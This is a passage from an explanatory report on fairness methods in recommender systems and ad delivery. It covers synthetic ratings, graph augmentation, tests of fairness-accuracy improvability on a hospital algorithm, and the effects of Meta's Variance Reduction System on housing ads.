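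Boratto and colleagues tested the method in their 2022 comparison, with groups defined by gender and age. These are the errors in stars, on LastFM as well as MovieLens, where they converted the number of plays to a scale of 1 to 5:

| Data and groups | Overall error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, gender | 0.894 → 0.890 | 0.034 → 0.034 |
| MovieLens, age | 0.894 → 0.892 | 0.034 → 0.040 |
| LastFM, gender | 1.490 → 1.189 | 0.145 → 0.029 |
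| LastFM, age | 1.490 → 1.185 | 0.033 → 0.052 |

On MovieLens, the artificial users slightly improved overall accuracy but did not narrow either gap. The gender result on LastFM looks like a large success. Men, who made up 58% of users, had the higher error there. Assuming they also supplied about 58% of the ratings, their error fell from about 1.55 to 1.20, and women's fell from about 1.40 to 1.17.

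However, the baseline was unusually poor. In the same comparison, another implementation of the same factorisation method had an error of 1.145 and a gender gap of 0.016 on LastFM before any fairness treatment, making it both more accurate and more equal than the model with artificial users. The extra ratings may mainly have corrected a poor fit, much as Yao and Huang's penalty did on simulated courses.

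### Adding links only for the worse-served group

Some recommenders represent the data as a graph that links each user to the items they have chosen. A graph neural network then calculates a user's vector partly from those items. In *Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) add links to such a graph after training, without changing the network's learned parameters. They add the links as if users in the worse-served group had chosen a few more items.

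An algorithm looks for new links that minimise the squared difference between the groups' ranking scores, plus a penalty that grows with the number of changes. To avoid narrowing the gap by making rankings worse for the better-served group, the researchers allow new links only for users in the worse-served group. This makes that outcome much less likely, although a new link can still affect other users through the item it leads to. They report that when the gap narrowed, the better-served group's score hardly changed.

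They also tried restricting the links further, for example to users whose ten recommendations contained nothing relevant, or to items that the worse-served group liked most. The restrictions made a large difference. For men and women on MovieLens, only combining these two restrictions narrowed the gap in all three networks. Some choices widened the gap even on the validation data used to select the links. On LastFM, unrestricted links widened the gender gap in one network, LightGCN, by 164% and the age gap by 271%.

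The best choices did not always carry over to new data. For gender on MovieLens, the added links eliminated the validation gap in LightGCN and another network, NGCF. On the test data, NDCG gaps of 0.014 and 0.017 remained, more than a tenth of the overall scores of 0.135 and 0.130. Once an algorithm has directly optimised the gap on validation data, that gap can be unreliable in the same way as a training gap.

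On LastFM, LightGCN had an NDCG of 0.409 and a gender gap of 0.030. Balanced resampling with the similar-users method had an NDCG of 0.411 but a larger gap of 0.106. The underlying models differ, so the added links may explain only part of the contrast. Boratto and colleagues say their 2023 method had a limited effect on NGCF and the third network, GCMC, whose predictions depend less on the graph.

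Researchers can also change the graph to achieve independence instead of equal accuracy, as in *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure*.

### When invented data make predictions worse

Invented entries are useful only if they are closer to the truth than the model's existing estimate. Take a student whose three exam scores each differ from the student's true level by random noise with a variance of 1. An estimate from these scores alone has an expected squared error of 1/3, or 0.33. Now give a synthetic copy a weight of one quarter, as in the earlier example with τ = 1. If the copy is wrong by b points, the expected squared error becomes

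$$\left(\tfrac34\right)^2\times\tfrac13+\left(\tfrac14\right)^2b^2=0.1875+0.0625\,b^2$$

The error falls to 0.25 if the copy is off by 1 point, but rises to 0.44 if it is off by 2, which is worse than having no copy.

STAFF is most likely to choose poor neighbours where it is most needed. It chooses neighbours by comparing vectors, and a vector based on three scores may describe the student poorly. Links between groups can also mislead the model. Suppose students with a certain disability do well in coursework but lose marks in timed exams. Linking them to non-disabled students with similar coursework results would make the model predict exam scores that are too high.

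Invented entries can also preserve the model's mistakes. In the extreme case, an engineer fills a student's empty cells with the model's own predictions for that student and trains the same model again. The existing vectors fit the new entries perfectly and were already the best solution for the real data, so they remain the best solution for both together, and retraining does not improve the predictions. STAFF's averages over several people can correct an error peculiar to one student, but not an error the model makes for all of them, such as underestimating every woman's interest in engineering.

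Real observations from other domains can supply information that the original data lack. *FairCDSR* (2025) uses people's behaviour in more than one domain, as a bookshop might use records of what its customers watch. It significantly narrowed the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups, largely by making recommendations more accurate for the disadvantaged group, and improved overall performance by 5 to 10%. Such a method can help less when people have little recorded behaviour in any domain.

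## Testing whether a fairness gain is a real improvement

Readers cannot check the claim that STAFF lowered both groups' errors because Ahn and colleagues did not publish those errors. A study that reports a fairness gain should give each group's error on held-out data, with and without the fairness method, and the largest group error in each case. It should also show how much the results vary across repeated experiments, and compare the fair model with an ordinary one tuned just as carefully.

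### How false gains arise

A weak baseline can make a harmful method look like levelling up. In this invented example, group A supplies 80% of the entries:

| Model | Error, group A | Error, group B | Gap | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, default settings | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.30 | 1.01 |
| Fair model, well tuned | 0.84 | 1.04 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary model, well tuned | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.84 |

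The fair model has lower errors for both groups, and a smaller gap between them, than the ordinary model on default settings. But when the ordinary model is well tuned, it has the same gap as the fair model and lower errors for both groups, so the apparent gain came entirely from tuning.

A fair model can easily get more tuning than the ordinary model by accident, because a fairness method adds settings such as the penalty weight. An engineer who tries twenty penalty weights has given the fair model twenty chances to do well. The ordinary model should get as many trials, and the engineer should choose each model's settings on validation data, keeping the test data for the final comparison.

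Noise can also produce a false gain. Suppose researchers train an ordinary and a fair model five times each, on different random splits of the data, and find these gaps:

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| Fair | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.034 |

The method halved the gap in the first run but made almost no difference over five runs, so reporting only the first run would have overstated its effect.

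A measured error gap between groups may be entirely due to chance. The gap is an absolute value, so chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel out. If the true difference is zero and the measured difference varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.04, the average gap will be about 0.032. Reporting the signed difference avoids this problem.

Retraining a model from a new random starting point shows how much the result varies between training runs, but not how much it depends on which people are in the test data. To measure that, researchers need to split the data again or resample the test users.

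Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, found that many studies of recommenders built on language models report only a single run, even though such models can give different answers to the same request. They ask for repeated runs, robustness checks and accuracy baselines alongside the fairness scores. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* notes that recent work recommends dividing the data at one cut-off date for all users, because a model may otherwise learn from behaviour from after the time of the prediction.

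### Old methods under a common protocol

In 2022, Boratto and colleagues compared published methods under the same conditions, and some of their results appear above. They found 15 papers that proposed ways to make recommendations fairer to users, but could get only eight of the methods to work with reasonable effort. Only two of those eight papers linked to complete code. For most of the others, Boratto's team had to contact the authors.

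The tests of the eight methods used MovieLens, with 6,040 users, and a LastFM collection with 268 users, grouping people by gender and then by age. Where dates were available, the most recent fifth of each user's ratings or plays served as test data. Every model was tuned both with and without the fairness method.

For predicted ratings, the comparison covers 13 combinations of model and method. Counting the published results gives these totals:

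| Data and groups | Gap narrowed | Unchanged | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, gender | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| LastFM, gender | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| MovieLens, age | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| LastFM, age | 1 | 0 | 12 |

The gap narrowed in only 15 of 52 cases. Some of the methods aim for independence rather than equal errors, but even without them, the gap widened in 22 of the remaining 36 cases.

Overall accuracy usually changed little. On MovieLens, no method changed the rating error by more than 0.017 stars. Overall error fell in only 3 of the 15 cases where the gap narrowed, and the two largest of these improvements started from very weak baselines. One was the model with artificial users described earlier. The other was a graph network on LastFM, whose error fell from 1.609 to 1.283 while its gender gap shrank from 0.151 to 0.038. Its error was still higher than the 1.239 obtained by predicting average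 ratings.

Making predicted ratings more alike for two groups can widen the gap between their errors. On MovieLens, two of the three independence penalties that Kamishima and colleagues tested made the distributions of predicted ratings for men and women much more alike, but the error gap grew from 0.029 to 0.046. If women supplied a quarter of the ratings, their error rose by about 0.020 stars and men's by about 0.003. But when the researchers grouped users by age, the same penalties narrowed both the difference in predictions and the error gap.

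A gap can also change direction as it shrinks, and the smaller figure can then hide a large loss for one group. A method by Burke and co-authors bases each user's recommendations on equal numbers of similar users from each group. On LastFM, it reduced the gender gap in NDCG, the score for ranked lists, from 0.128 to 0.072. The signs of the published gaps show that women had better recommendations before the change and men had better ones afterwards. Since men were 58% of users, women's score must have dropped by more than a third, from about 0.42 to 0.26, while men's rose from about 0.29 to 0.33.

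The smaller group was also sometimes better off to begin with. On LastFM, women, the smaller group, had better rankings than men with all ten models tested, and the difference was significant for seven. When users were grouped by age, the smaller group had the lower rating error in both data sets.

The LastFM results are less certain because the sample is small. A gender gap of 0.046 in NDCG was not statistically significant on LastFM, while a gap of only 0.006 was significant on MovieLens.

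*Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* called in 2023 for standard fairness measures and better comparisons between methods. Some later replications study fairness to items and their suppliers rather than to users. *Fairness for All* (2023) examined whether reordering recommendations to help groups of suppliers harms individuals within those groups. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists a 2025 replication by Nguyen and co-authors on fairness to products recommended in bundles. The reconstruction of CatFAIR described earlier is a more recent replication on fairness to users, but it covers only one method.

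### Testing whether a better algorithm exists

A replication compares existing methods, but a regulator or company may want to know whether an algorithm in use could be made fairer without losing accuracy. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this.

Let $U_A$ and $U_B$ be the algorithm's accuracy for the two groups, on a scale where higher is better, and let D be the gap on the chosen fairness measure. A new algorithm counts as an improvement if

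$$U_A^{\text{new}}>(1+\Delta_A)U_A^{\text{old}},\qquad U_B^{\text{new}}>(1+\Delta_B)U_B^{\text{old}},\qquad D^{\text{new}}<(1-\Delta_D)D^{\text{old}}$$

The analyst chooses the three values of Δ in advance. If all three are zero, accuracy must rise for both groups and the gap must narrow, but by any amount, so levelling down cannot pass. The analyst can also set stricter thresholds, such as requiring the gap to shrink by at least 20%.

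The null hypothesis is that no permitted algorithm achieves this. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the people in the data at random into two halves.
2. Use one half to search for a promising new algorithm, by any method.
3. On the other half, test the three conditions separately, which gives three p-values. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the condition were false.)
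4. Keep the largest of the three.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with new random splits, and take the median of the p-values.

At the 5% significance level, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis if the median is below 0.025.

The split keeps lucky results from counting in an algorithm's favour. An algorithm chosen because it did well on the first half of the people will usually do less well on others, so its performance on that half would overstate its quality.

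Keeping the largest p-value means all three conditions must pass. If the new algorithm is not an improvement, at least one condition is false, and that condition will rarely pass its test by chance. The analyst therefore doesn't need to correct for running three tests. The p-values come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test half with replacement to estimate how much the results vary.

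The threshold of 0.025 accounts for the repeated splits. If each split has at most a 2.5% chance of a false rejection, then on average at most 2.5% of the splits reject falsely. The chance that at least half of them reject falsely is therefore at most 5%, since otherwise the average would be higher than 2.5%.

Repetition also makes cheating harder. An analyst could repeat a single-split test many times and report only the best result. With ten independent attempts at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection is 40%. If the test uses the median p-value of seven splits, rejection requires at least four p-values below 0.025, which would happen by chance about once in 78,000 tries if the splits were independent. Real splits share the same data, so they are not independent and the protection is weaker. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the protection still works when the number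 of splits is large enough.

### A hospital's algorithm

They applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to choose patients for a programme of intensive care management. The data cover 43,202 White and 5,582 Black patients, the same 48,784 people as in the chronic-illness example above. The hospital automatically enrolled the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores.

Accuracy for each group was the average number of active chronic illnesses that its enrolled members had in the following year, since the programme is meant for the sickest patients. Unfairness was the difference between the two averages. As a candidate, the researchers trained a random forest to predict the number of illnesses directly. These are the averages over seven splits:

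| Algorithm | Illnesses, enrolled Black patients | Illnesses, enrolled White patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's | 6.54 | 5.13 | 1.41 |
| Random forest | 7.60 | 7.35 | 0.25 |

Under the hospital's algorithm, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get a place. The random forest selected sicker patients in both groups and reduced the gap by 82%. The median p-value was 0.0001, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis that no improvement was possible.

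They then raised the values of Δ to find the largest improvement the data would support. The test still rejected the null hypothesis when they required the gap to shrink by up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group. When they instead required higher accuracy for both groups with no increase in the gap, the largest supported accuracy gain was 9%. Both limits are below the average gains because they allow for sampling error.

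This success is consistent with the earlier finding that the inputs in these data are skewed towards White patients. Skew limits how equal the best algorithms can be, but the hospital's algorithm was far from the best because it predicted healthcare costs, which are a poor guide to health needs.

However, the accuracy measure covers only the patients who got a place, so it does not count how many sick people in each group the programme missed.

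A failure to reject the null hypothesis is harder to interpret, because there may be no better algorithm, the sample may be too small, or the search in step 2 may have missed a good candidate. In that last case, another search method could lead to a different answer.

### The necessity defence

The test was designed with US discrimination law in mind. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one protected group, such as a race or sex, more than another, whether or not anyone intended this. In January 2025, Auerbach and colleagues described a typical case under federal law as beginning with evidence of such a disparity. The organisation using the policy can then argue that it is necessary for a legitimate aim, such as hiring people who can do the job. Even if this defence succeeds, the policy is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same aim.

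The test addresses the dispute over alternatives. If the hospital had argued that it needed its algorithm to find the sickest patients, a federal agency could have used the result above to reject that defence. In employment cases, the two sides argue over the evidence, which gives the challenger a motive to look for favourable splits of the data. When an organisation receives federal funding, the agency providing the money investigates.

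Courts differ on whether the size of a disparity matters. In its manual on federally funded programmes, the Justice Department told investigators to consider whether the disparity was "large enough to matter". An analyst can use the values of Δ to test whether a disparity has fallen by a particular amount.

The test's result can depend on how the organisation defines its aim. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by the healthcare costs of enrolled patients instead of their illnesses, the test did not reject its null hypothesis. A hospital that could justify targeting expensive patients would have had a stronger defence. An analyst may also use one accuracy figure for the whole population, but then a new algorithm could pass by helping one group at the other's expense.

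### Estimating the frontier from a sample

Yiqi Liu and Molinari estimate the whole fairness-accuracy frontier instead of looking for one better algorithm. Their method relies on the set of achievable group errors being convex, meaning it has no holes or dents. The straight lines that touch the edge of such a set at every angle describe it completely.

Each line corresponds to a pair of weights, a and b, on the two groups' errors. For a yes-or-no decision, finding the lowest possible value of

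$$aE_A+bE_B$$

does not require a search through every algorithm. The researchers estimate, for people with the same recorded facts, how much loss each decision would cause in each group. They then choose the decision with the lower weighted loss for everyone with those facts. Repeating this for all weights traces the outline of the feasible set. To reach the stretch of the frontier where both errors rise, one of the weights has to be negative.

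We can then compare an existing algorithm with the outline. Suppose its errors for the two groups are 0.20 and 0.30, which average 0.25 with equal weights, and the lowest achievable average is estimated at 0.24. If some other algorithm does better under each choice of weights, the existing one is inside the feasible set, and both of its errors could be lower without a wider gap. But a difference of 0.01 might be sampling error. Liu and Molinari calculate how much the estimated outline can vary by chance across all the weights at once, which allows a proper test.

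The same estimates can show how far an algorithm is from the fairest point on the frontier, or whether banning an input such as group identity is the best policy. The 2025 version by Molinari and Liu uses debiased machine learning, a technique that makes the final result less sensitive to errors in the estimated losses.

Auerbach and colleagues' test can be used to answer fewer questions than Liu and Molinari's method, but it applies to more situations. For example, it can handle a fixed number of places, or a rule that a higher income must never reduce someone's chance of a loan. Liu and Molinari's method assumes that the designer may use any algorithm based on the given inputs.

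Both methods also assume that the outcomes are known for everyone in the sample. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* relaxes this assumption in two ways. One is to give more weight to outcomes that were unlikely to be observed, which works if the recorded data explain which outcomes are missing. A rating that had a one-in-five chance of appearing in the data would count five times. This weighting fails if people choose films for reasons the data do not record, such as a friend's advice, and those reasons also affect their ratings.

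The other approach makes no assumption about why outcomes are missing. For yes-or-no decisions, with fairness measured by statistical parity, one can sometimes construct an algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The October 2026 draft does not yet include applications to real data.

### The test applied to a rating model

Suppose a film service wants to know whether it can make its matrix factorisation model fairer to women without making predictions worse for men. Accuracy here means a low rating error, so the engineers would require a lower error for each group and a smaller gap between the groups' errors. Auerbach and colleagues note that their results also hold for differences instead of ratios.

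Requiring error to fall for both groups would reject some good models, such as one that levels up by lowering women's error without changing men's. The engineers could allow for this by accepting a very small increase in men's error, such as 0.005 stars, provided they chose the limit before seeing the results.

A harder problem is that the test assumes each rating comes from a different person, when one user may supply hundreds. If the engineers split the ratings at random, most users will appear in both halves. A user with unusual tastes would then affect both the search and the test, and the bootstrap would count each of that user's ratings as independent evidence.

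The effect on the uncertainty can be large. Suppose 100 women have 30 test ratings each, and the correlation between the errors of any two ratings by the same woman is 0.1. The standard formula for grouped data shows that the variance of the average error is

$$1+(30-1)\times0.1=3.9$$

times as large as it would be with independent ratings. The 3,000 ratings contain about as much information as 770 independent ones, and the true margin of error is almost twice the one the bootstrap would report.

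The engineers should therefore split the users instead of the ratings. They would use half of the users to learn the films' vectors and choose a fairness method and its settings. For each user in the other half, they would keep the films' vectors fixed, calculate the user's vector from their earlier ratings, and predict their later ones. The "algorithm" in the test is then a rule that turns a rating history into predictions.

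If the model in use learned from the test users' later ratings, its errors would look too low, so the engineers would have to retrain it, too, on the first half of the users. The test would then compare two ways of building a model, rather than evaluate the exact model that customers see.

Next, the engineers would add up each test user's errors and count that user's ratings. A group's error is its total error divided by its total number of ratings, and the test can be used with such ratios. In the bootstrap, they would draw users at random, each with all of their ratings.

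A small fall in the gap takes many users to detect. Suppose the new model changes each user's average error by an amount that has a standard deviation of 0.1 stars across users. A test on half of the MovieLens users would have about 846 women and 2,174 men, and a fall in the gap would be significant if it exceeded about 0.008 stars. A test on half of the LastFM users would have only about 56 women and 78 men, so the fall would have to exceed 0.034 stars. Most of the changes in the LastFM gap in the 2022 comparison were smaller than that.

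Splitting by user still leaves a link between the two halves. All predictions for a film use the same vector, so an error in that vector affects the predictions for everyone who rated the film. This matters little if the service only wants to draw conclusions about its current films. To cover future films, the engineers would also need to resample the films.

Researchers who cannot split the data by user, for example because the model cannot compute a vector for a new person, can still resample whole users in the bootstrap. This gives a more realistic margin of error, but the proof no longer guarantees the rate of false rejections.

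### Equal averages and unequal users

A model can pass this test and still make predictions worse for many people. If error rises by 0.2 for a fifth of group B and falls by 0.3 for the rest, the group's average error still falls from 1.20 to 1.00. *Fairness for All* cites a survey in which 67% of studies of fairness in recommendation dealt with groups, so most would not detect such losses.

*Stairway to Fairness* shows that recommendation quality can be much more unequal between individuals than between groups. The study used language models to recommend films to 620 MovieLens users, divided into 12 groups by gender, age and occupation. It measured inequality in NDCG with the Gini index, which is 0 if all scores are equal and approaches 1 if one person or group has the entire total. For the most accurate model, the index was 0.130 between groups and 0.705 between individuals. On a larger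 LastFM dataset, the figures were 0.162 and 0.462.

Part of this inequality comes from the way ranked lists are scored. Only 38% of the MovieLens users had any relevant film among their ten recommendations, so the other 62% scored zero, which alone puts the Gini index at 0.62 or above. Some of those users may have been unlucky with one short list, and only repeated tests could show whether the same people always get poor recommendations. Rating errors are less affected, because a prediction can be slightly wrong instead of counting as a complete miss.

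Dividing users more finely does not solve the problem. Inequality between groups generally grew as the researchers combined more attributes to define groups, but inequality within the groups remained almost as high as among all users. The researchers suggest adding a term for differences within groups to the training objective. As with a gap penalty, a model could reduce this term by making predictions worse for the users who have the best ones.

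Measures of individual fairness also need careful reading. Individual fairness usually means treating similar people alike, but *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* notes that most measures compare all users, however different they are. It also gives an example of two measures that both run from 0 (fairest) to 1. For the same set of systems, one gave scores between 0 and 0.04 and the other between 0.6 and 1. A study can avoid some of this confusion by reporting how many people in each group have a higher error than before, and how large the error is for the worst-served tenth.

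### When fairness and accuracy improve together

Ma and colleagues argue that researchers should not assume that fairness and accuracy must conflict. Correcting a model's bias towards popular items, or its reliance on misleading patterns in the data, can improve both. Other changes, such as giving rarely chosen items more exposure, may make recommendations less relevant.

The hospital's algorithm supports their view, since a better choice of what to predict helped both groups. Once an algorithm reaches the frontier, it can no longer improve in both fairness and accuracy, so a large gain in both is also a reason to check that the baseline was properly tuned.

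Ma and colleagues add that researchers have tested most methods only on fixed sets of recommendations. Little is known about whether the gains last once people respond to what they see and the system learns from their responses.

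## Levelling down in Meta's ad delivery

Most evidence on fairness methods comes from fixed data sets, but Meta has used a fairness method on live users in the United States since 2023 to decide who sees housing ads on Facebook and Instagram. A legal settlement requires the company to narrow a gap between groups, but not to improve the outcome for any of them.

Meta chooses each ad by auction, using learned predictions of how likely a user is to respond, and not with a factor model. The settlement regulates exposure, which is how often each group sees an ad, rather than prediction error. Higher exposure is better, so levelling down here means narrowing the gap without increasing any group's exposure.

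### What the settlement regulates

According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government alleged in a June 2022 complaint that Meta's housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. A court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty at the time, and agreed to build a new delivery system.

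Delivery can favour one group even if the advertiser targets everyone. An ad aimed equally at men and women may reach mostly men because the algorithm predicts that men are more likely to click, or because other advertisers pay more to reach women.

Meta's remedy is the Variance Reduction System, or VRS. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it compares the people an advertiser targeted with the people who saw the ad. Each time an ad appears on someone's screen counts as one impression. The eligible ratio, $e_g$, is group g's share of the recent impressions, from all advertisers, that went to the targeted users. The delivery ratio, $d_g$, is the group's share of this ad's impressions. The variance is

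$$V=\frac12\sum_g\left|e_g-d_g\right|$$

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, and the ad appears 600 times to men and 400 times to women, the variance (not in the statistical sense) is 10%. Showing the ad 200 more times to women or 200 fewer times to men would reduce it to zero. The formula uses only shares, so the total number of impressions doesn't affect it.

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced targets that Meta had to meet in stages. They set the share of housing ads whose variance must be within a limit:

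| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checks compliance using figures that Meta supplies every four months. These figures don't include what advertisers paid. The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026.

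Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found two more weaknesses in the targets. One is that the targets count impressions rather than the number of people who saw the ad. If 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women have equal impressions.

Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, whatever its size. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using a sample of 32,867 political ads as a stand-in for housing ads. The 10% target for race lets Meta leave out 19% of ads. If those were the largest ads, they would account for 79% of all impressions. This calculation shows what the targets allow, and is not evidence that Meta exempts large advertisers.

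### How the system changes delivery

When a user is about to reach a space for an ad, the eligible ads compete on their total value, and the highest wins. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) gives the calculation, to which the VRS adds a multiplier m:

$$\text{total value}=m\times\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{ad quality}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Suppose the bid times this rate is 4 and the quality score is 1. With m = 1, the ad's total value is 5, and it loses to a rival worth 6. With m = 1.5, its value is 7 and it wins. With m = 0.5, its value is 3.

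The system chooses the multiplier without access to the user's gender or race. Its inputs are the ad's current variance and a vector that summarises the user's past activity. Meta updates the variance after each batch of impressions and adds random noise to protect privacy. The system learns from simulated auctions which users are likely to bring the ad's audience closer to the target. Training rewards impressions for underserved groups and penalises impressions for overserved ones. Each training round covers a fixed number of impressions, so the reward depends on who sees the ad and not on the total number of impressions.

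Timmaraju and colleagues ran a two-week experiment on Meta's live system, testing one version that could only raise bids and another that could also lower them. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10%, compared with ordinary delivery.

| Version | Reduction, gender | Reduction, estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 54% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 76% | 54% |

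Lowering bids improved the fairness score, but it also lets the system level down. In the published design, a raised bid would put the ad at the top of the auction about 40% of the time, while a lowered bid would put it at the bottom about 85% of the time. The second version also lowers the bid whenever the first would have left it unchanged, including when the gender and race parts of the system disagree. If the deployed system works the same way, it is better at withholding an ad than at winning extra impressions for it. Timmaraju and colleagues report the effect on variance but not on cost or the number of people reached.

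### Paired ads with and without the system

Imana and colleagues measured those effects from outside the company, as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns on the VRS, and once without the label. Meta may reject housing ads that lack the label, so they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead.

The researchers built their audiences from North Carolina voter records, with 30,000 people in each, balanced by race and gender. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers arranged the audiences so that they could infer race from location. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. Six ads, two attributes (race and gender) and three repetitions gave 36 pairs.

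Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it. Variance by gender was below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs even without the VRS, so there was less to correct.

These figures need some caution because Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that used the VRS. Those ads therefore look close to the target partly because the target was estimated from them. Still, with the VRS, ads for golf and for a hair product associated with Black women both came within ten percentage points of the same racial mix, though they would normally attract different audiences.

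With the VRS, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. The two results are closely linked because the budget was fixed. For example, $20 reaches 1,250 people at $16 per 1,000, but only 1,116 if that rate rises 12% to $17.92.

Meta pointed out in its 2023 paper that changing a multiplier does not necessarily change what an advertiser pays, because the price also depends on the competing ads. The average cost can still rise, because a larger multiplier can win auctions against stronger rivals, where impressions tend to be expensive, and a smaller one can lose impressions that would have been cheap. The paper predates the evaluation by more than two years, so it is not a reply to these findings.

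For the hair product, Imana and colleagues also published the number of people reached in each group. In four of the six pairs, the VRS reduced this number for both groups, which is extreme levelling down. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain for the other. An ad that met the variance limit in this way would count as a success under the settlement. (The published version contained errors in the figures for men, which the researchers later corrected without changing their conclusions.)

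Six pairs are a small sample. The two versions of each ad also ran on different audiences, to stop them from bidding against each other, so they may have faced different competition. The average over all 36 pairs is stronger evidence that the labelled ads reached fewer people.

The label may also do more than turn on the VRS. Meta's 2023 paper describes removing information related to protected characteristics from the models that deliver housing, employment and credit ads. With less information, those models might choose audiences less efficiently, which could account for some of the extra cost. The campaigns may also be unrepresentative, because they ran for only a day and the VRS took a few hours to have an effect.

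### Employment and credit ads

Meta also said it would extend the system to employment and credit ads in the United States, which the settlement did not require. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users, compared with 55–60% with an employment or credit label and 60–65% with no label. The system thus changed delivery much less for employment and credit ads than for housing ads, and their estimated variance stayed above 10%.

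These labels could help explain why housing ads cost more. If Meta removes the same information from its models for all three categories but corrects delivery strongly only for housing, any extra cost of the housing label over the other two would come mainly from the VRS.

The lawyer Berty Bannor said in an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, that a ruling by the Dutch human rights institute had confirmed that Meta discriminates by gender when it shows job ads. That case concerned Meta's ordinary ad delivery, not the VRS.

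### Keeping the total number of impressions

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a doctoral thesis, examines fairness trade-offs in online advertising. Imana and colleagues describe simulations by Baumann and co-authors in which fairness rules for ad delivery risked levelling down. Requiring that the total number of impressions not fall removed that risk.

An invented example shows why competition matters. A housing ad appears 600 times to men and 400 times to women, and the platform must make the numbers equal. Many advertisers want to reach women, so each extra impression for a woman displaces an ad worth 5 cents more than the housing ad. Each impression withdrawn from a man goes to an ad worth only 1 cent less. The platform has three simple options:

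| Option | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Total | Auction value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delivery | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | – |
| Levelling up | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | $10 |
| Transfer | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | $6 |
| Levelling down | 400 | 400 | 800 | $2 |

If the rule limits only the gap, the cheapest option is to show the ad less often to men, which does nothing for women. As with a strong gap penalty, the platform can comply by making the better-served group worse off. If weaker competition to show ads to women lowered the price of an extra impression to half a cent, levelling up would be the cheapest option, at $1.

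If the total must stay at 1,000 or more, the platform can no longer level down, and its best remaining option is the transfer. More generally, the number of impressions women receive is their share multiplied by the total, so if their share rises and the total doesn't fall, they must receive more impressions. Men may still lose impressions, so the rule does not guarantee levelling up.

The two rules also distribute the losses differently. Under the gap-only rule in the example, men lose 200 impressions, women gain none, and the housing advertiser loses 200, while the platform gives up little. Under the rule on total impressions, men lose 100, women gain 100 and the advertiser keeps all 1,000, but the auction's value falls three times as much.

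The platform's pricing determines who pays for that loss. If it charges the housing advertiser full price for the more expensive impressions, a fixed budget may no longer buy 1,000 of them. To buy that many, the advertiser would have to spend more or the platform would have to offer a discount. In the paired experiments, advertisers paid more per person and fewer people saw the ads. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could instead share the cost by changing how it prices these ads.

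They also tested a simpler way to balance an audience, dividing the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the vast majority of comparisons, the four campaigns together reached more people in each group than a single campaign with the VRS, and at a lower cost per person. Balancing the audience therefore did not require the losses seen with the VRS. But they didn't compare the split budget with ordinary delivery, so the test doesn't show that splitting levels up. Equal budgets also do not guarantee equal impressions, and most advertisers don't know their audience's race and gender. Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates it already makes for the VRS.

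A rule on total impressions would need a reliable baseline, since nobody can observe how often the same ad would have appeared without the VRS. Meta could estimate this on average by continuing to deliver a random sample of ads without the VRS, as it did in its own experiment. A platform could also satisfy the rule by showing an ad more often to fewer people. Ebadolahi (2025) therefore recommends judging delivery by the number of people reached, as well as ruling out levelling down, in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer based on the evaluation.

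Extra housing ads also take space from other ads. Meta raised this problem for job ads in its 2023 paper, where balancing the audience for one job could displace ads for jobs that interest users more. A limit that protects one ad's total delivery does not protect the ads that ad displaces, some of which may also offer work, credit or a home.

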